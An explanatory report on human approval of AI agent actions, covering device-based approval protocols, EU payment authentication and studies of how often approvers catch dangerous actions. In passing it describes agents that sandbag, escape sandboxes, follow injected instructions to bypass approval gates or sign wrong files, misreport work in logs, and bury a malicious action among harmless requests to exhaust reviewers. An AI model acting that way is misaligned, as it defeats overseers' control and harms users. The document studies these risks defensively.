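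Anthropic does not claim that training is enough. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributes the summer's incidents involving its models to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had previously placed more of the blame on the test set-up. In a letter to Congress, it called some incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked that back, according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

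The company has combined both approaches in response. It has tightened containment and monitoring, and it argues that lasting progress depends on understanding how misalignment arises. It presents its classifier as an improvement for people who would otherwise approve every prompt or turn prompts off, but still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to critical systems.

A guarantee enforced from outside the AI would also leave some problems for training to address. Anthropic's risk report considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks. A model that did this while helping with safety research might never propose an action that a classifier or a careful person would block.

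## How a device can prove that a person approved an action

Before the bank pays the $48,000 invoice, it needs proof that the finance director's own device signed the approval and that she saw the payment she was signing for. Breckenridge and colleagues worked out what a device must be able to do to prove this. They call a protocol that does this an inalienable human-in-the-loop protocol, or I-HITL, because the agent cannot take the approval away from the person.

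### Four parties and four kinds of channel

The model has four parties. The human is the finance director. The platform is her work computer, which the agent controls. The service is the bank, which holds each payment until it has proof of approval and then carries out exactly what she approved. The trusted device is a phone or other gadget outside the agent's control.

The researchers assume that the agent has completely taken over the platform, although many real agents have much less access. They think this assumption is right because agents have already escaped restricted environments by exploiting misconfigurations, and language models can find unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems. A guarantee that holds even after a complete takeover also doesn't depend on which tools the agent has at any given time.

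The parties exchange messages over channels, and each channel has a label that describes what the agent can do to the messages on it.

| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent forge messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

The agent can delay or delete messages on any of the channels, so a protocol can guarantee that unapproved payments are blocked, but not that approved ones go through.

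### What the bank wants to be sure of

An I-HITL protocol starts with enrolment, in which the bank obtains a verification key, vk, for the director's device. Each time the bank wants approval for a message m, such as a payment order, the parties run an approval procedure that gives the bank a proof, π. The bank then computes Verify(vk, m, π), which is 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise.

The protocol has to satisfy two conditions. Completeness means that if everyone follows the protocol, the agent does not interfere and the director approves m, the bank ends up with a valid proof. Without this condition, a bank could achieve perfect security by refusing every payment. Approval-binding means that a service accepts an approval only for the exact message a person saw and approved:

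If Verify(vk, m, π) = 1, then the person received a request for m and approved it.

This must hold however the agent behaves. It may interfere with enrolment and run any number of approval sessions at the same time. The definition even lets the agent decide how the director answers each request. If it gets her to approve an absurd payment, the protocol has still worked, because it fails only if the bank accepts a payment that she did not approve.

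The definition leaves out replay, in which the agent presents one genuine proof twice and the supplier gets $96,000. The bank can prevent this by putting a unique number in every payment message.

### Why the agent can stand in for the person

Suppose the director has only the firm's computer, so every message between her and the bank passes through the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no complete protocol can be approval-binding in this case.

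1. The director's part in the protocol is a known procedure, in which she reads a request, decides and replies. She starts with no secret that the agent lacks, so the agent can run its own copy of the procedure.
2. The agent orders a payment. When the bank asks for approval, the agent gives the request to the copy instead of to her, and sets the copy's decision to "yes".
3. The bank receives exactly the messages it would have received if she had approved. Because the protocol is complete, the bank must accept those messages.
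4. The real director never saw a request, so the bank has accepted a payment that she did not approve.

The result holds for every possible protocol, and would hold even if the director could do cryptography in her head. A password she had agreed on with the bank would not help much, because she would have to type it into the computer, where the agent could attach it to a different payment.

A passcode sent by email has the same weakness if the agent can read the inbox, because the check is then not separate from the platform that the agent controls. In experiments, Breckenridge and colleagues found that prompt injection can lead agents built on many leading models to bypass approval gates like those companies use today.

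### What a trusted device has to add

A trusted device can keep a secret key and sign messages with it. It helps only if the agent can impersonate neither the director to the device nor the device to the bank. The researchers' main theorem states this in terms of channels. A complete, approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- **Person and device:** the channel from the device to the person is confidential, or the channel from the person to the device is authentic.
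- **Device and service:** the channel from the service to the device is confidential, or the channel from the device to the service is authentic.

A secure channel counts as both confidential and authentic.

If the condition on the person and the device fails, the agent can read everything the device shows the director and forge everything she would send back. It can then use its copy of her procedure to answer the device, and the genuine device will sign a payment she never saw. If the condition on the device and the service fails, the agent can also run a copy of the device. The bank will then enrol a key that the agent made, and the agent can approve payments without the director's real device.

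The proof that the two conditions are also enough uses two ways to enrol a device and two ways to approve a message. Either enrolment method works with either approval method.

To enrol, the device creates a private signing key and a matching public key, which the bank will use as vk. If the channel from the device to the bank is authentic, the device sends the public key over it and the bank knows where the key came from. If only the channel from the bank to the device is confidential, the bank creates a temporary private key and sends it to the device over that channel. The device then signs its own public key with the temporary key. The agent never learns the temporary key, so it cannot use it to sign a public key of its own.

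If the channel from the director to the device is authentic, she can approve a payment by sending its details to the device, which signs them. If the device has a private screen instead, it can show her the payment next to a fresh random code. She types both into the ordinary computer, and the device signs the payment once it receives the right code for it. The agent sees the code as she types it, but by then she has approved the payment, and the code can't be used for any other payment.

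Most devices have a button, and pressing it shows that the person agreed but not what she agreed to. If the agent controls the screen, it can show her a $480 payment while the device holds one for $48,000, and her press will approve the larger sum. The button becomes useful when the device also has a screen that the agent cannot imitate or draw over, so that she sees the message the device is about to sign. The screen and button together give her an authentic channel.

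### An honest approver and one who delegates

The bank cannot observe these channels directly, so it has to infer them from evidence the device supplies. The value of that evidence depends on how far the bank trusts the director. A device provides weak I-HITL if the theorem's conditions hold when she uses it as intended, and strong I-HITL if they hold even when she tries to hand her approvals over to the agent.

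She might try this because she is tired of approving payments, or because she wants to make a fraudulent payment and blame the agent. If the guarantee is weak, she can give the agent the means to approve for her, and the bank cannot tell the agent's approvals from hers.

The difference depends largely on the device's key. Without attestation, the bank cannot tell whether a key is inside a genuine device or in the agent's software, so even an honest director gets no guarantee. If the device attests to the key but lets the director copy it out, for example by displaying a recovery phrase, the bank relies on her to keep the copy to herself. An honest director will, which is enough for weak I-HITL, but a dishonest one can read the phrase to the agent, which can then sign exactly as her device would.

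A strong guarantee therefore needs a key that nobody can extract, and the device must attest both to the key and to the fact that it can't be extracted. The researchers also treat a key as shareable if the owner can get the same result another way, such as by registering a second device that the agent controls. The owner must also be unable to turn off a fingerprint requirement or set the device to accept approvals without her.

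Strong I-HITL stops the director from claiming afterwards that the agent hijacked her approval, though it does not stop her from paying an accomplice. She could still build a machine to press the button, much as missile officers used a spoon and string to turn a second key. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that agents cannot physically touch devices, and they argue that a person could not plausibly claim that such a machine operated without her knowledge.

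The model also includes only one person and one device, so it doesn't cover a director who lends her device to a colleague. Preventing that would require a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, at every approval.

### Which devices pass

Breckenridge and colleagues applied these tests to their own prototype, Countersign, and to devices and apps that people already use to log in or approve payments.

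| Device | Screen the agent cannot fake | Input the agent cannot operate | Key the bank can verify | Key the owner cannot share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a USB token with a screen and keypad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger hardware wallet running Countersign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Phone running Countersign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
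| Bank's handheld card reader, with card | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| World app, which proves that its user is a unique human | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Authenticator app that generates six-digit codes | No | No | No | No | None |
| Code sent by text message or email | No | No | No | No | None |

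A security key without a screen, such as a typical YubiKey, has a strong signing key and a touch sensor that software cannot trigger. But the director has to read the payment on another screen, and if that screen belongs to the agent's computer, she may approve something other than what she sees. Sending the request through a separate channel, as in the commercial gate that Naveen Kaul describes, should help if the agent cannot reach the screen where she reads it, but a signature from a screenless key still gives no evidence of what that screen displayed.

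One-time codes are weak proof that a person approved an action. An authenticator app computes its codes from a secret it shares with the service, which usually delivers that secret as a QR code on the computer's screen. An agent that controls the computer can copy the secret during enrolment and generate every later code. The app also doesn't show the action that the code will approve. Texted or emailed codes are weaker than app codes because any agent with access to the messages can read them.

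Push notifications come closer. Duo's app can display the action and require a fingerprint, and the researchers judged it in its most secure configuration, with passcodes and phone calls switched off. It still fails, because the user links the app to an account with an activation code shown on the computer, and an agent that reads the code can enrol its own key. The app also signs a request number that Duo chose, so the bank receives only Duo's assurance that the director approved, with no proof it could show to anyone else. A bank that trusted Duo to check everything properly could still get a strong guarantee on Android phones, but it could not verify that Duo had done so.

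The card readers that some banks issue for online banking are an intermediate case. The customer inserts a bank card, enters a PIN and the payment details, and copies the resulting code into the computer. The bank itself wrote the key into the card, so it needs no attestation. But the reader holds no secret of its own, so a customer who is tired of approving payments can leave the card in a reader attached to the computer and tell the agent the PIN.

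### Paying the invoice with Countersign

Countersign runs as an app on Android phones, iPhones and Ledger wallets, which are small devices that people mostly buy to protect cryptocurrency. The researchers wrote about 1,000 lines of core code for the service and about 150 for each app, and tested all three versions on real devices.

If the director enrols an Android phone, the bank sends it a random challenge, and the phone creates a key pair in its secure hardware. The phone returns the public key with a chain of certificates that leads to Google's root of trust. The bank can use the certificates to check that the hardware holds the private key, that each use of the key requires a biometric, and that the genuine Countersign app created it. A separate report signed by Google confirms that the phone's operating system is unmodified and that the app matches the version in Google's store.

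Later the agent reads the fraudster's invoice and orders the payment. The bank sends the payment message to the phone, and the app displays the amount, the payee and the account number. While this screen is open, the app blocks other apps from drawing over it. Another app might read the screen, perhaps for the agent, but this does no harm because the theorem requires only that the agent cannot forge what the director sees and sends.

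The director presses her finger to the sensor, which sends its reading directly to the secure hardware, bypassing the operating system. The hardware then unlocks the signing key, and the phone signs the exact text on the screen. The bank verifies the signature with the public key it enrolled and checks a fresh report on the phone's condition.

The secure hardware can verify the fingerprint but not what was on the screen when the person gave it. The link between the two depends on the app and the operating system. Android used to offer a stronger option, Protected Confirmation, in which secure hardware drew the prompt and signed what it displayed. Google deprecated it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain.

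The iPhone version depends even more on the operating system. Apple will confirm that the app is genuine but not that the phone is unmodified, and the key that Apple vouches for cannot require Face ID. The app therefore creates a second key that does require it, and signs that key with the first. The bank must rely on the app to report the Face ID requirement correctly, and strong I-HITL holds only if nobody has tampered with the phone's operating system.

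The director approves the same payment on the screen of a Ledger wallet, a separate device on which the agent cannot run code. The wallet's secure chip holds a signing key that never leaves it, and a certificate from Ledger lets the bank confirm that the key belongs to a genuine wallet and that the Countersign app is using it. To approve, she presses two buttons together on one model or holds a finger on the touchscreen on others. She has to trust much less software than on a phone, but must buy and carry another device. Ledger's existing apps cannot do this, so the bank would also need her to install one that can.

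### Europe's rule for payments

European banks have for years had to tie approvals to particular payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical rules for strong customer authentication, in which a customer proves her identity with at least two of three things: something she knows, something she has and something she is. For remote electronic payments, it also requires dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication produces a code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

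Dynamic linking resembles approval-binding but covers fewer details. A Countersign signature covers every character of the message, while the European code only has to cover the amount and the payee. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees, so the code alone would not expose an agent that moved money from one approved payee to another.

A code can also match a payment without the payer's involvement. If the agent orders a $48,000 payment to the fraudster and reads the texted code for that order, the code will match the amount and payee. The regulation tries to prevent this by also requiring banks to protect the information they display to the payer and guard against copying of the device or key. Where a customer uses a phone or computer for authentication, banks must also have ways to ensure that neither the payer nor anyone else has altered it. These requirements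 come close to the conditions for strong I-HITL, and even cover a payer who tampers with her own device. However, the regulation leaves the choice of mechanism to the bank, which can use the theorem to work out whether a particular mechanism is adequate.

The regulation also lets banks skip strong authentication in several situations that matter for agents:

- payments to someone on a list of trusted payees, although the payer must authenticate to create or change the list
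- repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, after the first
- remote payments of up to €30, as long as those since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five
- payments that companies make through dedicated corporate systems, if regulators accept that these are at least as secure

Each exemption is reasonable for a person paying her own bills, but it also gives an agent a way to avoid the approval check. If a building firm used a corporate system, its bank might never ask the director for a code.

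EU lawmakers are completing a new payment services regulation that also covers strong authentication (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026, but Parliament has yet to hold its second reading (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026).

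The draft would close one possible loophole. Merchants can charge a customer without fresh authentication in a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), such as a subscription payment, and a company might try to classify an agent's purchases as MITs. The payments specialist Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that this would fail under the Council's text. A customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. The exemption also requires an agreement with the merchant, whereas customers usually give their instructions to the agent. A customer could still set up a standing mandate directly with the merchant, but she would have to authenticate if she did so remotely and her payment provider was involved.

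### Keys that the agent itself can use

Some agents, such as coding agents that sign changes to software, need signatures too often for a person to approve each one. A company can give such an agent access to a hardware keystore, a chip or module that creates a private key and signs with it but never releases it. The agent can then get signatures but cannot leak the key.

However, the keystore will sign any request that arrives through a valid session, whether it came from the owner or from hidden text in an email. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, describe this as a confused-deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. They tested three models that tended to follow injected instructions. With the hardware in place but no other checks, the attacks got the agents to sign the wrong file in 18 of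 108 trials.

None of these attacks succeeded once the researchers added their own checks. In the most effective check, the operator recorded a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact file to sign, before the agent read anything. The system then rejected any file that did not match the hash, which the agent could not change.

The researchers also tried an AI judge that compared each request with the operator's original instruction. When the operator had asked for a signature on "contract.txt", the judge blocked all 60 attempts to substitute a file called "appendix_b.txt", but none of the 60 attempts to substitute one called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the guarantee should never depend on the judge. If the operator cannot specify the file in advance, their system asks a person for approval. In their attack trials of this fallback, nobody answered, so the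 requests timed out and the keystore signed nothing. The trials did not test whether a person would have noticed the wrong file.

They suggest using the same method for payments, by committing to the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. The building firm could take the amount from its purchase order and the account number from its supplier records. The white text in the invoice would then have no effect, even if the director didn't notice it. Unlike the supplier list, this method also fixes the amount, so an added delivery charge would send the payment back to the director.

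*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design that combines keys for the agent with approvals by a person. The design borrows from passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate key pair for each website. The browser determines which site the user is on, so a fake site cannot trick her into using the real site's key. Passkeys normally require a human gesture at every use, which an agent working alone cannot provide.

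In Ganesan's design, a separate program holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The software that runs the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, so a hijacked model cannot log in to an attacker's site with a key meant for somewhere else. A person signs a mandate with her own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, when the agent's authority expires, and which actions need fresh approval. If the mandate allows it, the agent can pass part of its authority to another agent, but never more than it has.

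When an action needs fresh approval, the program sends a summary to the person's device, and her passkey signs a hash of that exact action, so the signature cannot be reused for another action. But an ordinary passkey does not display the action it signs, so she depends on the software that displays the summary. Breckenridge and colleagues' reasoning implies that the service would also need evidence that this software is genuine and that the agent cannot interfere with the screen. Ganesan's threat model excludes attackers with full control of the developer's machine, which is the case I-HITL addresses. The design has no full implementation yet, so its cost and usability are unknown.

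### What a valid proof leaves open

Every device that passes the test depends on a company. On a phone, the evidence depends on Google or Apple, whose servers must be available during enrolment. A Ledger wallet needs its manufacturer's certificate only at enrolment, but the bank still has to trust Ledger to have issued it properly. The theorem's proof also assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature, so a new attack on the underlying cryptography could undermine all these devices at once.

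Attestation describes a device's state at one moment, and an attacker may compromise the device later. Countersign requests a new report from Google at each approval, but Android checks its system software only when the phone starts, so the report could miss an attack that happened after the last restart. On an iPhone, the bank gets no new evidence of the phone's state after enrolment.

Countersign deliberately has no key recovery. If the director could restore her key from a backup, she could also give the backup to the agent, and the guarantee would drop from strong to weak. If she loses her phone, she has to enrol a new one, and the bank must verify that she is the person enrolling. Banks and employers will be tempted to offer something easier, such as a texted code for people who have lost their phones. An agent could then use the texted code to bypass the secure device at any time.

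The guarantee also applies only to services that check for proof of approval. The bank has to modify its systems and decide which actions need approval. It must consider sequences of actions too, because the agent can withhold messages. If the director approves a payment and then approves its cancellation, the agent could pass on the first approval and delete the second.

The method would be harder to extend to the computers on which AI companies run their own models, because an agent there might be able to operate the gate that is supposed to control it. Breckenridge and colleagues say that such work would have to begin with a service isolated from the agent.

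They also suggest that regulators could use strong I-HITL to put into practice laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight but doesn't specify how a company should prove it. A signature would be good evidence that a person approved an action, but not that she paid attention to it. A director who touches the sensor out of habit produces the same valid signature as one who has just called the supplier to check the account number.

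## How often human approvers catch a dangerous action

The finance director's approval protects the building firm only if she would refuse a bad payment. Researchers have tested how often people refuse by mixing bad requests with ordinary ones. People stopped between one in seven and three in four of the bad requests, depending on the test.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the largest of these tests before making its action classifier the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

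The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. If so, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than a loss of attention.

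### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so having a person approve every command as well would have added about half a percentage point.

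The testers added little as a second check, catching only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5.2%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught 13.6%, or about 16. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but that whole range is below 13.6%. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, perhaps because they looked more like routine work.

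Adding a second human approver would not make up for much of this inattention either. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 25%. Requiring more than one approval is still useful against a dishonest approver.

### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with its classifier. Developers who could lose their company's database might also read more carefully than paid testers in a test environment. And because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the study could not show whether people become more careful after a near miss.

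The testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which probably helped them. The fraudulent invoice would be harder to catch because nothing about the account number looks wrong.

The classifier's 89% catch rate depends on which commands the study used. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and an obviously dangerous command probably fits that description. An early version missed 17% of real dangerous actions, so 89% may somewhat overstate how many the classifier catches in ordinary use. But it would have to miss far more than 17% to do as badly as the testers.

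Anthropic found a similar difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model judged how much harm the agent had done in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. The percentages also don't measure how common such harm is in unflagged sessions.

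People did much better in an independently funded experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the user's stated goals and seven unrequested actions that went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones, letting through 96 of 238 (40.3%).

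Some of those approvals were arguably reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, they approved 32% of the other actions. But 12 of the 34 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions of each action instead of shell commands, they had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the requests went beyond what the user had asked for. A person who refuses a request every few minutes has a reason to keep reading, but almost every request in a long coding session is harmless.

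### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that occurs when people have to approve many requests. It includes tiredness and habituation, in which people stop noticing a prompt because they have seen it so often without consequence. People can habituate without feeling tired.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, according to Anthropic. A plan describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, so a user can judge it without decoding a command. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality and not its safety, but they show that the same users will read and refuse a request when they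 understand and care about its subject.

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched to a mode without permission checks or told the program to stop asking for permission to run a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026), 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, which means many people try to save their attention for riskier requests.

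*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code later does not make up for a careless approval, because a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without a close look more often than those who did not. Perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents, but the result suggests that warning people about the danger is not enough.

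The best field evidence of attention fading comes from code review, where a person decides whether to accept a change to a software project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

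The agents may have improved, which would justify approving more of their work. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments. Approval rates for human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Their median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that agent-written changes were piling up in their queues. The data fit a mixture of growing trust, growing workload and habit.

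### A model in which asking more lowers safety

Asking a person to review more actions could make a system less safe if the person's attention runs out. Turan (2026) explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* using a computer simulation that draws on earlier research into fatigued reviewers. The simulation's results depend on assumptions about how a reviewer tires.

In the simulation, a guard gives each action a risk score and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

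r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests. By request 45 the chance of catching a dangerous action is down to 60%, and from request 65 onwards it stays at 20%.

Suppose the building firm's agent takes 100 actions in a day and the 65th is a fraudulent payment. If the gate sends the finance director every action for approval, she has a 20% chance of catching the fraud when she reaches it. If the gate sends her only one action in five, she reaches the fraud after about a dozen requests and will catch it, provided it is among the actions sent to her. Sending her everything is better only if the selective gate would miss more than 80% of the dangerous actions.

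Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of them dangerous enough to need a person's approval or to be blocked. More danger got through when the guard asked a person to approve every action than when it asked about 64% to 72% of them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
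| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, each harmless request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so dangerous actions that come later receive less scrutiny. An attacker can exploit this. With a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. With a guard that sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. A misaligned or hijacked agent could try the same thing, because it decides how many requests to make and in what order.

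The exact percentages mean little outside the simulation. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than any real approver would see, and nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers of agent actions. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. If people start at 17%, asking them less often will keep them from getting worse, but to become good reviewers they also need to understand what they are approving.

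### What the approver can see

Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Such a prompt can be accurate but give the user very little information. For example, "python3 setup.py" runs whatever is in setup.py, so a person who approves it without opening the file doesn't know what the command will do.

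*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. People are more likely to publish dramatic failures, so these numbers do not show how often each problem occurs. The two problems are connected, since people have little reason to keep reading prompts that don't make clear what a command will do.

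Some dangers do not appear in the requested action. Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

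Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used this example to design a better prompt in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Their interface quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and adds a sentence explaining that the file contains raw invoice records. The reviewer can click through to the recorded steps that support the sentence. The interface does not indicate whether the action breaks the rule, so the reviewer still has to decide.

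The researchers compared four interfaces with 80 volunteers, 20 for each interface. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
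| Exact details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a linked summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the plainest interface to the fullest. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The linked summary contained the same facts as the log, so the difference between those two interfaces shows the effect of organising the facts. After statistical adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points (95% interval: a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8). The summary may well help, but a study of this size can't rule out that it makes no difference.

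With the better interfaces, people also refused slightly more legitimate requests and took about twice as long over each decision as they did with the short description. The summary gave no advantage over the log for violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as people in each group approved seven of 30.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, since half of the requests they saw were unsafe. The researchers warn that habituation could become the main problem when unsafe requests are rare. They did not preregister their analysis.

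### Automation bias

A clearer display can also make people trust a system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports without checking it, even when contrary evidence is available. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect a well-rested person making her first decision of the day.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a session with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent uses a web browser for a person. The agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant read the log and believed it, although the browser showed only two items.

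The researchers then built an interface meant to make errors easier to find. It listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked each to the supporting evidence. It also listed the agent's assumptions. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both this interface and a version of the original to judge the correctness of the agent's answers, half of which were wrong.

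When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two answers out of 48, which could easily be chance. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain came entirely from people mistakenly rejecting fewer correct answers.

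Users' confidence changed more than their accuracy. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface and 4.8 with the new one. The researchers suspect that confidence rose because of the green check marks, which the interface showed even when the agent's record wrongly listed a requirement as met. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but they suggest that users' confidence may be a poor way to judge an approval screen. Yan's participants also reported a strong sense of control under every permission system, including the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

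A summary of consequences carries the same risk. Hossain and colleagues build theirs from a trusted record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account, so that the agent can't use the summary to persuade the approver. But in their test, the software that detects violations raised an alert in 107 of 120 cases, missed seven and gave no clear result in six. A person who relied on it would probably approve most of the seven. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

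### How rare the bad requests are

The tests of human approvers differ in their participants, tasks and definitions of a bad request, so their results are not directly comparable. Even so, people did worst in the test closest to ordinary use.

| Test | How common bad requests or answers were | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompts while coding | One in each session | 13.6% |
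| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either interface | 4 of 8 | About 54% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked summary | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

A finance director might approve legitimate invoices for years before she sees a fraudulent one, so a bank should not expect her to match the 75.8% result, even with the same screen.

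### Which decisions to give to people

These results favour asking people to approve only the few actions where a mistake would be serious, and explaining each one well. No study here tested that combination over months of real work, so the evidence for it comes from combining results from different settings. Reducing the number of prompts alone is unlikely to be enough. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved the routine actions and sent people only ten approval requests instead of 18. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who saw everything, a difference that could be due to chance.

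Where a rule can settle the matter, software should apply it without asking. People find it hard to write such rules for themselves. Yan had another group write standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about unrequested actions, they approved two thirds of those actions. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to say yes, so it is less cautious than it looks. A building firm that never wants its agent to read employees' medical records should choose "never".

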